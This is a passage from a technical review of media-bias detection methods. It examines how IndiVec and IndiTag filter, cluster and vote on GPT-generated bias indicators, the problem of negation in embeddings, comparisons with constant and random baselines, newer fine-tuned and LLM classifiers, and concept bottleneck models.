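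The closest test of a filter like IndiVec's comes from patent classification. In *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification*, Yoo, Zhang and Cao (2025) had a language model assign patents to technical classes and write a rationale for each decision, then trained a smaller model on the results. In one version, a second language model scored the rationales from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped those below 5. The smaller model reached a micro F1 of 0.893, compared with 0.942 when they kept every rationale. Yoo and colleagues suggest that filtering by a single score can discard useful rationales and keep harmful ones that meet its narrow criterion.

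An average of three signals did better, with a micro F1 of 0.960. The signals were the second model's score, the similarity among several rationales for the same patent, and the similarity between a rationale and the definition of the patent class. The average also correlated more strongly with ratings from people with patent-examination experience (0.685, compared with 0.528 for the second model's score alone).

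The definition was the most useful of the three signals, but it would be hard to reproduce for media bias. Patent classes have official definitions, but "left-leaning" has none, and using one written for the purpose could favor indicators that match stereotypes. Strict filtering also hurt performance on rare classes. When Yoo and colleagues raised the cutoff on the combined score from 0.8 to 0.9, micro F1 rose but macro F1 fell from 0.462 to 0.404. A strict filter on indicators might likewise remove those for the less common kinds of bias first.

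IndiVec's score is probably higher for statements that sound like familiar signs of a leaning, and it may contain some information about strength. To test whether higher scores correlate with truth, strength or neither, researchers could draw a few hundred indicators from across the range of scores. Annotators would then check each one against its original article and against a sample of left, right and neutral articles.

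### Grouping similar indicators

IndiTag's second filter clusters the indicators that pass verification, to remove near-duplicates and prevent any one kind of statement from filling the database. Lin and colleagues cluster the embeddings by Euclidean (straight-line) distance and set a maximum distance, α, for indicators in the same cluster. They keep only the indicator nearest the centre of each cluster, called the representative. The paper doesn't give the value of α or the number of clusters.

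Suppose that five indicators have these positions on a sheet of paper:

| Indicator | Label | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Uses negative language about Trump" | Left | (1, 1) |
| B: "Describes Trump's conduct in harsh terms" | Left | (1, 2) |
| C: "Presents Trump as unfit for office" | Left | (2, 1) |
| D: "Quotes Trump's critics and supporters" | Neutral | (4, 1) |
| E: "Reports Trump's statement without comment" | Neutral | (4, 3) |

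Suppose α, the maximum distance allowed between any two members of a cluster, is 1.5. A is 1 away from both B and C, and B and C are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so these three form a cluster. D is 2 away from its nearest neighbours, C and E, so D and E each remain alone. The centre of the first cluster is the average of its members' positions, (1.33, 1.33). A is 0.47 from the centre and B and C are each 0.75 from it, so A is the representative. The database now contains A, D and E.

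Suppose that a new text has a descriptor at (1, 1.5) and that the three nearest indicators vote. Before clustering, these are A, B and C, so the text gets the label "left" by three votes to none. After clustering, they are A, D and E, so the text gets the label "neutral" by two votes to one. The real systems have thousands of indicators, and IndiVec uses ten votes for each descriptor, so one cluster will rarely change the label. But clustering gives a statement that GPT-3.5 wrote for 200 articles the same weight as one it wrote for a single article.

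Clustering removes a distortion if the statement was frequent because GPT-3.5 kept reusing phrases from the guide, since that frequency is weak evidence about the articles. But if the statement was frequent because left-leaning outlets describe Trump harshly more often than others do, clustering discards useful evidence.

Clustering also hides disagreement about labels. If a cluster contains 60 left and 40 right indicators, a nearby descriptor would have received about six left and four right votes before clustering. After clustering, it matches one representative with one label, which may be the less common label in the cluster. Storing the counts for each label with the representative would avoid this loss.

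### IndiTag's results compared with IndiVec's

The table shows the scores on the biased class, first for IndiVec and then for IndiTag. IndiTag's F1 on the Media Frames Corpus is calculated here from its precision and recall.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipBias | 0.627 → 0.629 | 0.716 → 0.724 | 0.669 → 0.673 |
| BASIL | 0.322 → 0.352 | 0.349 → 0.342 | 0.335 → 0.347 |
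| BABE | 0.629 → 0.664 | 0.789 → 0.691 | 0.700 → 0.677 |
| Media Frames Corpus | 0.869 → 0.864 | 0.786 → 0.800 | 0.825 → 0.831 |

The gains are small, and F1 on the biased class falls on BABE. Precision, recall and the share of biased sentences imply that accuracy there still rises slightly, from 0.667 to about 0.675. They also imply that IndiVec labeled about 62 percent of BABE's sentences biased and IndiTag about 51 percent, much closer to the annotators' 49 percent. IndiVec's F1 was higher because labeling too many sentences biased raised its recall.

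This would make sense if frequent bias indicators had been outvoting the neutral ones in IndiVec, but Lin and colleagues don't test that explanation. They also mention other engineering work on the filters, so clustering may not explain the whole difference.

### Opposite statements in one cluster

"Uses positive language about Trump" and "uses negative language about Trump" differ by one word but point to opposite leanings, so clustering should keep them apart. However, embeddings often put such sentences close together. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which have high cosine similarity. Embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, and these two sentences have nearly the same words. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of text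 similarity mainly reflects topic and leaves out negation.

In a more worrying example, *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises this to 0.98, so the contradiction is closer than the rewording.

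For embeddings of length 1, cosine similarity converts directly into Euclidean distance:

d = √(2 − 2 × cos)

A similarity of 0.96 gives a distance of 0.28, and 0.98 gives 0.20. Any α large enough to merge the rewordings would therefore also merge the contradictions. But the sentence in this example has 44 words, so a negation changes only a small part of it. Indicators are much shorter, so a single word may have a larger effect.

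An embedding may still contain information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that embed images and text together and found that adding "not" to a phrase moves its embedding by about 31 percent of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. A program could look for movement in that direction. Cosine similarity doesn't distinguish this movement from any other small difference, and for embeddings of length 1, the phrase and its negation would still have a similarity of about 0.95.

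These examples concern negation, but the same problem probably affects opposites such as "positive" and "negative", because they also tend to appear among the same words. Researchers could test this by reversing the key word in a few hundred indicators and writing a paraphrase of each original. If the reversed indicators were usually closer to the originals than the paraphrases were, no value of α would group the paraphrases with the originals and keep the opposites apart.

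If the worked example also included "Uses positive language about Trump", with the label "right", at (1.5, 1.5), this indicator would be 0.71 from each of A, B and C. It would join their cluster and move the centre to (1.38, 1.38). As the nearest indicator to that centre, it would become the representative and replace the three negative statements. An article that attacks Trump could then get the label "right" with an explanation that it praises him. Without clustering, the three left indicators could have outvoted the one on the right.

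Clustering the left, right and neutral indicators separately would prevent this error, but Lin and colleagues don't mention doing so. A better embedding model would help more, because the systems also use embeddings to match new texts to indicators. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports that further training on examples written by a language model significantly improved an embedding model's handling of negation, while its performance on general tests stayed comparable.

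### How many indicators are enough

Lin and colleagues also varied the size of IndiVec's database. On BASIL, 500 indicators did nearly as well as the full set of 19,377. Adding indicators from BABE and the Media Frames Corpus to those from FlipBias did not significantly improve results on the FlipBias test articles.

Many of the indicators may therefore be redundant, which supports clustering them. But BASIL is a weak test of what a larger database can add. The full system's F1 on BASIL is 0.335, about the same as that of a program that always answers "biased", although its macro F1 of 0.586 is much higher than that program's. Lin and colleagues expect that texts from many sources would still require a larger and more varied database, which is plausible but untested.

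Research on concept bottleneck models also suggests that a small, well-chosen set of concepts can be enough. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) built classifiers for six image datasets and two text datasets. They repeatedly chose, from a large pool, the concept that best accounted for the remaining differences from an unrestricted model. The classifiers stayed close to that model's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as comparable methods. This procedure selects concepts for what they add to the prediction, which neither of Lin and colleagues' filters measures directly.

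A smaller database would also make human review practical. At one minute per indicator, a person could read 500 indicators in a little over eight hours, while 19,377 would take about 323 hours. Checking whether each statement is true would take longer, because the reviewer would also have to read the original article, which in FlipBias averages 909 words.

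## How matched indicators decide the label

Once the database is complete, IndiVec can classify new texts without further training. Lin and colleagues give GPT-3.5 the text and nearly the same prompt that produced the indicators, but leave out the label. GPT-3.5 writes a few short statements, called descriptors, about the text, and IndiVec looks for stored indicators that resemble them.

Long articles get only slightly more descriptors than single sentences. A FlipBias article averages 909 words and 4.0 descriptors, while a BABE sentence averages about 33 words and 3.3 descriptors. A long article can therefore affect the label only through the few points that GPT-3.5 picks out.

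Lin and colleagues use descriptors because a news text and an indicator are different kinds of writing. A report about a border wall mentions migrants and Mexico, whereas the indicator that fits it may mention only negative language about Donald Trump. To illustrate this, they plotted the embeddings of 50 BABE sentences, their descriptors and the five indicators nearest to each, reduced to two dimensions. The sentences were scattered, while the descriptors and indicators clustered together. This clustering is weaker evidence than it seems, because the plot included only indicators that the system had chosen for being close to the descriptors.

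### From descriptors to votes

The system embeds each descriptor with the same model it used for the indicators and calculates the descriptor's cosine similarity to every indicator in the database. For each descriptor, it keeps the M indicators with the highest similarity. Lin and colleagues set M to 10. Each of these indicators contributes its stored label (left, right or neutral) as one vote, so a text with n descriptors receives n × 10 votes:

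label = most frequent value among y(1,1), …, y(1,10), …, y(n,1), …, y(n,10)

For example, y(2,3) is the label of the third-nearest indicator to the second descriptor. A BASIL sentence gets 27 votes on average, and an article in the Media Frames Corpus gets 42.

The tenth-nearest indicator counts as much as the nearest, even if it is much less similar to the descriptor. The system also has no minimum similarity, so every descriptor gets ten votes even if nothing in the database fits it. For the Reuters report on Russia's Olympic ban, one descriptor mentioned evidence of "unprecedented systematic manipulation". The nearest indicator was "Provides details of the alleged robbery and the athletes' actions", which must come from an article about something else. Both concern athletes and wrongdoing, but a reader would learn nothing about the Reuters report from the match.

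An indicator can also vote more than once. GPT-3.5 wrote two descriptors for the BABE sentence about Trump "tarring" Mexican migrants: that it describes his statements negatively, and that it frames them as damaging to relations with Mexico. The two descriptors' lists of ten nearest indicators may well overlap, and the formula counts a shared indicator twice, so the twenty votes may represent far fewer than twenty separate pieces of evidence.

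### Two ways to count the same votes

Suppose that a text has three descriptors and that their nearest indicators vote as follows:

| Descriptor | Left | Right | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Describes the governor's plan in harsh terms" | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| "Criticises both parties' budgets" | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| "Quotes two independent economists" | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 12 |

Neutral has 12 of the 30 votes, more than either left or right, so the text is neutral by plurality. But if the system first pools left and right into "biased", that label wins by 18 votes to 12.

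Lin and colleagues give the text the "majority value" among the votes, each of which can have one of three values. Read literally, this is the plurality rule, with left and right converted to "biased" only after the count. But they don't say so explicitly, and they tested the system on datasets reduced to two labels, so they may have combined the left and right votes before counting.

The choice between the plurality and pooling rules could change many labels. If the indicators were divided equally among the three labels and matched texts at random, then with 30 votes per text, the plurality rule would call about two thirds of texts biased and the pooling rule about 96 percent. But the plurality rule could wrongly label an article that sneers at both parties as neutral, because its votes could be split between left and right.

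Lin and colleagues use the same voting method in IndiTag. A bar under each descriptor shows the shares of left, neutral and right votes, so a user can see when a vote was close. They call these shares probabilities, but six left votes out of ten do not mean that a descriptor has a 60 percent chance of coming from a left-leaning text. Nobody has checked the shares against the actual labels, and the ten indicators may repeat one another.

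### Accuracy with GPT-3.5

Lin and colleagues compared IndiVec with four alternatives in 2024. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-3.5 on FlipBias, the source of IndiVec's indicators, and also prompted GPT-3.5 directly, with and without solved examples. Each cell in the table gives F1 on the biased class, then macro F1. The last row, calculated for this report, shows the scores of a program that always answers "biased".

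| System | FlipBias | BASIL | BABE | Media Frames Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.905 / 0.862 | 0.320 / 0.161 | 0.659 / 0.330 | 0.811 / 0.500 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.911 / 0.898 | 0.330 / 0.239 | 0.547 / 0.282 | 0.903 / 0.503 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.329 / 0.437 | 0.044 / 0.468 | 0.322 / 0.511 | 0.523 / 0.373 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 0.606 / 0.498 | 0.295 / 0.505 | 0.602 / 0.547 | 0.791 / 0.494 |
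| IndiVec | 0.669 / 0.532 | 0.335 / 0.586 | 0.700 / 0.663 | 0.825 / 0.518 |
| Always "biased" | 0.75 / 0.37 | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.66 / 0.33 | 0.92 / 0.46 |

(Two of BERT's macro F1 scores differ from those in the main comparison. The 0.862 on FlipBias comes from another table in the same paper and agrees with BERT's precision and recall, unlike the 0.899 in the main comparison. The 0.161 on BASIL corrects the apparent swap of micro and macro F1.)

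The fine-tuned models are far ahead on FlipBias. They may partly be recognising outlets, since the training and test articles come from the same outlets. On BASIL and BABE, both models label nearly every sentence biased. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5's result on BABE is also hard to interpret. If 49 percent of the sentences are biased, a model that finds every biased sentence must have a precision of at least 0.49, but GPT-3.5's published precision is 0.377. Lin and colleagues probably tested it on a different selection of sentences.

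IndiVec has the best macro F1 on the other three datasets, though its lead on the Media Frames Corpus is only 0.015. It also has a higher macro F1 than prompted GPT-3.5 on all four. But Lin and colleagues' claim that IndiVec consistently outperforms ChatGPT across metrics is too strong, because zero-shot GPT-3.5 has higher precision on BABE. GPT-3.5 found only 20 percent of the biased sentences, but 82 percent of the sentences it flagged were labelled biased, compared with 63 percent for IndiVec. An editor who mainly wants to avoid false alarms might prefer GPT-3.5.

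### Comparison with a constant answer

A program that always answers "biased" finds every biased text, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of texts that are biased, p. Its F1 on the biased class is therefore:

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

On BASIL, for example, p is 0.196, which gives 0.392 / 1.196 = 0.33. The last row of the table above has the results for all four datasets.

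By this measure, IndiVec is worse than the constant answer on FlipBias and the Media Frames Corpus, about equal to it on BASIL and slightly better on BABE. IndiVec also has lower plain accuracy than the constant answer on the first three datasets. It is right about 57 percent of the time on FlipBias, compared with about 60 percent for always answering "biased", and about 71 percent of the time on the Media Frames Corpus, compared with about 85 percent. On BASIL, it is right 74 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for always answering "non-biased".

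Macro F1 is fairer because it also counts how well a system recognises unbiased texts, which a program with only one answer can't do. Take 1,000 BABE sentences, of which 493 are biased. IndiVec's precision and recall imply roughly these counts:

| | IndiVec answers "biased" | IndiVec answers "non-biased" |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled biased | 389 | 104 |
| Labelled non-biased | 229 | 278 |

IndiVec's F1 is 2 × 389 / (2 × 389 + 229 + 104) = 0.70 for the biased class and 2 × 278 / (2 × 278 + 229 + 104) = 0.63 for the non-biased class, for an average of 0.66. Always answering "biased" scores 0.66 on the biased class and 0 on the other, for an average of 0.33. IndiVec's lead grows from 0.04 on the biased class to 0.33 on the average because it correctly labels 278 sentences as non-biased, while the constant answer gets all of them wrong.

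On all four datasets, IndiVec has a higher macro F1 than a program that always gives the same answer, but that program is easy to beat because it scores zero on one class. A stricter baseline is a program that answers "biased" as often as IndiVec does but picks the texts at random, which would have a macro F1 of about 0.50 on every dataset. IndiVec beats this baseline by about 0.17 on BABE, 0.09 on BASIL, 0.04 on FlipBias and 0.02 on the Media Frames Corpus.

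The matched indicators therefore contain useful information about bias in sentences but very little about the labels of whole articles, even though the indicators come from articles. This may be partly because only BASIL's and BABE's annotators were looking for bias in the text itself. Four descriptors may also be too few to represent a 900-word article.

### Training on more than one dataset

BERT fine-tuned on FlipBias alone is a weak baseline for classifying sentences, because its fine-tuning data contained only full articles. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on each of the other datasets and on all four together. The table shows macro F1, again with the apparent swaps on BASIL corrected.

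| System | FlipBias | BASIL | BABE | Media Frames Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on FlipBias | 0.862 | 0.161 | 0.330 | 0.500 |
| BERT trained on BASIL | 0.294 | 0.692 | 0.647 | 0.136 |
| BERT trained on BABE | 0.397 | 0.557 | 0.749 | 0.417 |
| BERT trained on Media Frames Corpus | 0.376 | 0.190 | 0.342 | 0.568 |
| BERT trained on all four | 0.859 | 0.606 | 0.740 | 0.594 |
| IndiVec | 0.532 | 0.586 | 0.663 | 0.518 |

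BERT trained on BASIL reached 0.647 on BABE, close to IndiVec's 0.663, although it was not trained on BABE either. Much of the FlipBias model's failure therefore seems to come from moving from articles to sentences. But the BASIL model did very badly on both sets of articles, whereas IndiVec never fell far below 0.5 or did worse than chance.

When trained on labelled sentences from BABE itself, BERT reached 0.749, which is 0.086 above IndiVec. A single model trained on all four datasets had a higher macro F1 than IndiVec on every one of them. Lin and colleagues point out that this model did not perform best and take that as further evidence for IndiVec, but IndiVec beats it only on F1 for the biased class on BASIL, by 0.335 to 0.306. IndiVec's advantage is that it can classify a new kind of text without labelled examples of it. A newsroom that already has a few thousand suitable examples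 would get better labels from BERT.

### The contribution of the guide and the descriptors

Besides verification, Lin and colleagues tested the descriptors and the guide to the five bias categories by removing them. Without descriptors, the system compares the text's own embedding with the indicators. The table shows precision on the biased class. Its first row gives the approximate share of biased texts in each test, which is also the precision of random guessing.

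| Version | FlipBias | BASIL | BABE | Media Frames Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Full system | 0.627 | 0.322 | 0.629 | 0.869 |
| No guide | 0.629 | 0.239 | 0.577 | 0.876 |
| No descriptors or verification | 0.616 | 0.286 | 0.569 | 0.859 |
| No guide, descriptors or verification | 0.605 | 0.209 | 0.498 | 0.850 |

The guide improves precision on sentences but not on articles. On the Media Frames Corpus articles, removing it mainly made the system answer "biased" less often. On the BASIL sentences, removing it made the system answer "biased" more often. Precision fell by a quarter, but F1 barely changed because recall rose from 0.349 to 0.528.

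The effect of the descriptors is less certain, because Lin and colleagues don't state whether the version without descriptors also lacks verification. The layout of the results suggests that it does. If so, removing descriptors lowered F1 on FlipBias and BABE and raised it on BASIL and the Media Frames Corpus. If that version lacks only the descriptors, F1 fell by 0.010 to 0.037 on all four datasets. Precision fell on all four either way, so descriptors probably help a little.

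The version with none of the three parts is no better than guessing, since its precision stays within 0.02 of the share of biased texts on every dataset. It still has the highest F1 of any version on FlipBias (0.741) because it labels almost every article biased. Lin and colleagues also attribute this score to high recall.

The guide may also explain some of IndiVec's lead over direct prompting. *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, reached an F1 of 0.53 on BABE when the prompt defined broad types of bias, and did better when the prompt defined narrower ones. With Lin and colleagues' zero-shot prompt, it reached 0.322. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5 and different test sentences, so the difference is only suggestive. Lin and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would give GPT-3.5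 the guide and ask it for the label without any database.

### Newer classifiers for sentences

Small fine-tuned models now score much higher than IndiVec on BABE. In *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026) fine-tuned four models on about 2,700 BABE sentences, training only small added parts and leaving most of each model unchanged. They then tested the models on BASIL without further training. The table shows macro F1.

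| System | BABE | BASIL |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| IndiVec (2024) | 0.663 | 0.586 |

RoBERTa's score on BABE is close to the best that Chen and colleagues reported. The BASIL results matter more for IndiVec, because neither IndiVec nor these models were trained on BASIL. Three of the four models beat IndiVec there, so it no longer has a clear advantage on an unfamiliar dataset. However, the newer models were trained on sentences and tested on sentences, which is easier than being trained on articles and tested on sentences, as IndiVec was.

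Fahs and colleagues used one split of the data and one random seed, so gaps of one or two points mean little. Differences in procedure also affect scores. An earlier model they cite scored 0.814 in its original study and 0.836 when another team retested it. The retesting team reported 0.93 for its own fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, averaged over five splits of BABE.

The drop of 15 to 21 points between BABE and BASIL is partly due to different definitions of bias. BASIL includes informational bias, which a model trained on BABE isn't trained to detect. Fahs and colleagues can't separate this cause from differences in topic or from the conversion of BASIL's marked spans into sentence labels.

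Fahs and colleagues also tested four models without bias training. These were built for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. Each model judged whether a sentence supported the statement "This example is biased". Three of the four scored 0.49 or 0.50 on BABE, about chance, and the best reached 0.63. Fahs and colleagues suggest that such models judge what a sentence asserts, whereas bias by word choice often leaves the assertion unchanged. They didn't test instruction-following models such as GPT or Claude, so these results don't show how well a current chatbot would label the same sentences.

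### Newer language models for articles

Large language models have improved at labelling articles too, but results from early 2026 remain modest. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models label 12,000 articles from ABP, split equally among left, centre and right. Each model received the headline, the text and a few solved examples.

| Model | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
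|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.462 | 0.480 |
| GPT-5 | 0.448 | 0.475 |
| Grok 4 | 0.398 | 0.429 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.289 | 0.373 |

Guessing would be right a third of the time. The commercial models chose "centre" too often, which Kennedy and colleagues think may come from cautious safety training. Most of these models also largely agreed with one another. They may have assessed the articles in a similar way that differs from AllSides' ratings, or they may just share a tendency to choose "centre".

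*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) tested older OpenAI models on ABP with different prompts. It includes one of the few direct tests of adding bias indicators to a model stronger than GPT-3.5.

| Model and information in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, short definitions of left, centre and right | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, same definitions | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, detailed list of indicators | 0.59 |
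| GPT-4o, definitions and lists of outlets by leaning | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, explanation followed by self-criticism | 0.51 |

The detailed list included signs such as support for generous government services on the left and for gun rights on the right. It lowered accuracy by three points, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model considered only the listed signs. The drop is small, and their prompt had GPT-4o choose the label itself, whereas IndiVec decides it by a vote. The improvement from the lists of outlets again suggests that recognising the source helps with these labels.

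For comparison, Wang and colleagues cite 0.51 for the BERT model that Baly and colleagues fine-tuned on the same dataset, and 0.72 when that model also received the Twitter biographies of the outlets' followers. We can't rank GPT-4o above Claude Sonnet 4.5 from these studies because the teams used different samples and prompts.

Poor labels don't fully explain the low scores. Two trained members of Wang and colleagues' team labeled 60 short news extracts. One matched the outlet's rating on 54 and the other on 49. GPT-4o matched only 42 percent of a much larger set of such extracts when it also had the headline and gave a brief explanation. The 60 extracts were hand-picked, but the annotators' results suggest that the wording often contains more information about the outlet's leaning than GPT-4o used.

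### Whether the indicator layer still improves accuracy

With GPT-3.5, IndiVec's indicator layer raised macro F1 by 0.02 to 0.12 over few-shot prompting, depending on the dataset. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o and keeping the same definitions raised accuracy on ABP by 22 points, so a newer model would probably outperform the original IndiVec by answering directly. We can't check this on the same articles because Lin and colleagues mention a three-way test of IndiVec on ABP but report no scores for it.

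The original IndiVec now trails a fine-tuned classifier by about 0.19 in macro F1 on BABE. A developer would accept that gap only to get the explanations or because labelled sentences were unavailable.

Rebuilding IndiVec with a 2026 model would also improve it, since the model would write better indicators and descriptors. But the vote would still use the labels of short statements that an embedding model scores as similar, not the newer model's own classification of the whole text. Voting this way helped GPT-3.5, which rarely answered "biased" without examples. It could lower the accuracy of a model that already classifies most texts correctly, because one poor match can add ten wrong votes.

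Developers could measure the effect by having one current model label the same BABE and BASIL sentences in three ways: directly, with the guide alone, and through descriptors and voting. If the model labeled as accurately with the guide alone as with the full system, the database would add nothing to accuracy, and the reason to keep it would be the explanations.

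## Classifiers that weigh natural-language concepts

IndiVec counts an indicator only when it resembles a descriptor, so no indicator has a fixed influence on the label. The main alternative is to score every text on the same list of readable concepts and fit a simple predictor to the scores. The predictor's weights show how much each concept counts, and a reader can change a score to see whether the label changes.

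### From concept scores to a label

A concept bottleneck model has two parts:

y = f(g(x))

Here x is the text, g turns it into a list of concept scores, and f predicts the label y from those scores alone. In most versions f is linear, which means it multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

For example, a model might score the BABE sentence about Trump "tarring" Mexican migrants on three concepts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights are invented for illustration.

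| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a loaded word | +2.0 | 1 | +2.0 |
| Gives only one side's view | +1.0 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Attributes its judgements to a source | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | | | −1.5 |
| Total | | | +1.5 |

A total above zero means "biased". The formula 1 / (1 + e^−total) converts it into a probability, here 0.82.

A reader who thinks "tarring" is a fair summary of what Trump said can change the first score to 0, which researchers call an intervention. The total then falls to −0.5, the probability falls to 0.38, and the label becomes "non-biased". Changing only the second score leaves the total at +0.5 and the label at "biased", so the label depends on the disputed word. In IndiVec, a reader could delete a descriptor and recount the votes, but would not learn how much loaded words count in other sentences.

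In a standard concept bottleneck model, correcting one concept doesn't change the other scores, even when the concepts usually occur together. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) links concepts through hidden types of input, so correcting one updates the others. Suppose half of all texts are of an opinionated type. Loaded words appear in 80 percent of opinionated texts and 20 percent of the rest, while 70 percent of opinionated texts and 10 percent of the rest give only one side. Before any correction, the probability that a text is one-sided is 0.40. If a reader confirms that the text uses loaded words, the probability that it is opinionated rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability that it is one-sided rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58.

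Park tested this method on synthetic data and photographs, where corrections were more effective than in the other models compared. On bird photographs, it also identified the species 72 percent of the time, compared with 67 to 68 percent for standard concept models. The method might suit media bias less well, because a reader who rejected "tarring" as a loaded word would also lower the score for one-sidedness without expressing a view on it.

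### Concepts proposed from a classifier's mistakes

In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to choose the concepts. Their Text Bottleneck Model starts with no concepts and adds one at a time. In each round, the program picks training texts that have similar concept scores but that the current model predicts badly, and GPT-4 proposes a concept that would tell them apart.

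In one example, two restaurant reviews praise the food and the atmosphere, but one gives three stars and the other five. The three-star review complains about a limited menu, so "menu variety" separates them. GPT-4 also writes a question for measuring the concept, the possible answers and a guide to choosing among them. The program keeps the concept only if it improves predictions on a sample of 100 training texts by at least a set amount, and it stops after 30 rounds.

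For each new text, GPT-4 answers each concept's question and quotes the passage that supports its answer. The answers become scores of +1, −1 or 0, which a linear model weighs to classify the text. A reader can therefore see the weight of each score and check the score against the quoted passage.

Ludan and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets, most with 250 training texts and 250 test texts. One comes from the competition on extreme partisanship that Baly and colleagues discuss. The table shows accuracy.

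| Model | Partisan news | Fake news | Sentiment (average of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text Bottleneck Model | 0.804 | 0.755 | 0.896 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.852 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| GPT-4, up to ten solved examples | 0.808 | 0.842 | 0.840 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.776 | 0.846 | 0.825 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.791 |
| Word counts (naive Bayes) | 0.668 | 0.419 | 0.643 |

On partisan news, the concept model labelled 201 of 250 articles correctly, one fewer than GPT-4 prompted directly and 12 fewer than fine-tuned GPT-3.5. With so few articles, each score has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The concept layer seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly on this task, although its linear model was trained on 250 labelled articles and the GPT-4 prompt contained at most ten.

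The loss was much larger on fake news. Ludan and colleagues suggest that some concepts in that task depend on one another. For example, whether a claim is factual may depend on when someone made it, but a weighted sum treats the two separately. Informational bias could cause the same difficulty, because a detail may be slanted in one article and harmless in another.

Three of the researchers also judged the concepts for six datasets. They found 25 percent redundant, 15 percent too close to the label itself, 9 percent harder to measure than the label, 6 percent subjective and 1 percent irrelevant. Crowdworkers then answered the concept questions for two datasets. On the median concept, GPT-4 gave the same answer as the workers 89 percent of the time for restaurant reviews, but only 55 percent of the time for fake news. GPT-4 had, for instance, answered a question about fact-checking without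 access to any outside source. A concept such as "omits the other side's reply" would probably have the same problem, because the reply would have to be found outside the text.

A short list of weighted concepts can also reveal a fault in the dataset. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model relied on concepts that concerned only one of the two sentences, which reflects a known flaw in that dataset. If a model trained on FlipBias gave a large weight to a concept describing CNN's house style, a developer would see this shortcut in the list. It would be much harder to find among 19,377 indicators.

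### Scoring concepts with embeddings

Asking GPT-4 about every concept in every text is expensive. A dataset of 560,000 texts and 476 concepts would take about 267 million questions. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) replace the questions with embeddings. ChatGPT writes a list of concepts for each label, and the similarity between the embeddings of a text and a concept becomes the concept's provisional score. The researchers then train a language model to produce these scores and fit a linear layer that gives most concepts a weight of zero.

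Before training, Sun and colleagues correct the provisional scores. ChatGPT wrote each concept for a particular label. If a text has a different label, the program sets the concept's score for that text to zero. The table shows accuracy on film reviews, restaurant and business reviews, news topics and encyclopedia topics.

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding scores | 0.901 | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
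| Embedding scores, corrected | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.993 |
| Concepts scored by Llama 3 8B | 0.927 | 0.953 | 0.897 | 0.984 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned, no concepts | 0.946 | 0.978 | 0.951 | 0.992 |

With the correction, the concept model is as accurate as ordinary RoBERTa. Without it, the concept model does worse on three of the four datasets than the model that uses Llama's scores, although Sun and colleagues write that it significantly outperforms that baseline. They limited Llama to 1,000 texts per dataset because of the cost.

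The correction improves accuracy but can change what a concept means. Suppose ChatGPT wrote "praises tax cuts" for the label "right", and an article from a left-leaning outlet quotes such praise at length. The embedding score might correctly be high, but the program would set it to zero. After enough examples, the trained model would score something closer to "praises tax cuts and comes from a right-leaning outlet", though the concept's name would stay the same. IndiVec's deletion step similarly removes statements that disagree with the supplied label.

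Sun and colleagues had people rate how well each concept fitted the texts that scored highest for it. A text can fit a concept such as "praises tax cuts" perfectly and still score highly partly for another reason, so these ratings would not show that the score's meaning had changed.

### Adjectives chosen by experts

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier for hate speech and counter speech (replies that oppose it). The classifier describes each post with adjectives rather than generated statements or questions. Social scientists chose the adjectives from the research literature and their own expertise. A language model estimates how well each adjective fits the post. It gives probabilities rather than written answers, so the same post always gets the same scores. A small neural network then learns which adjectives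 matter for each label, with a penalty for using too many.

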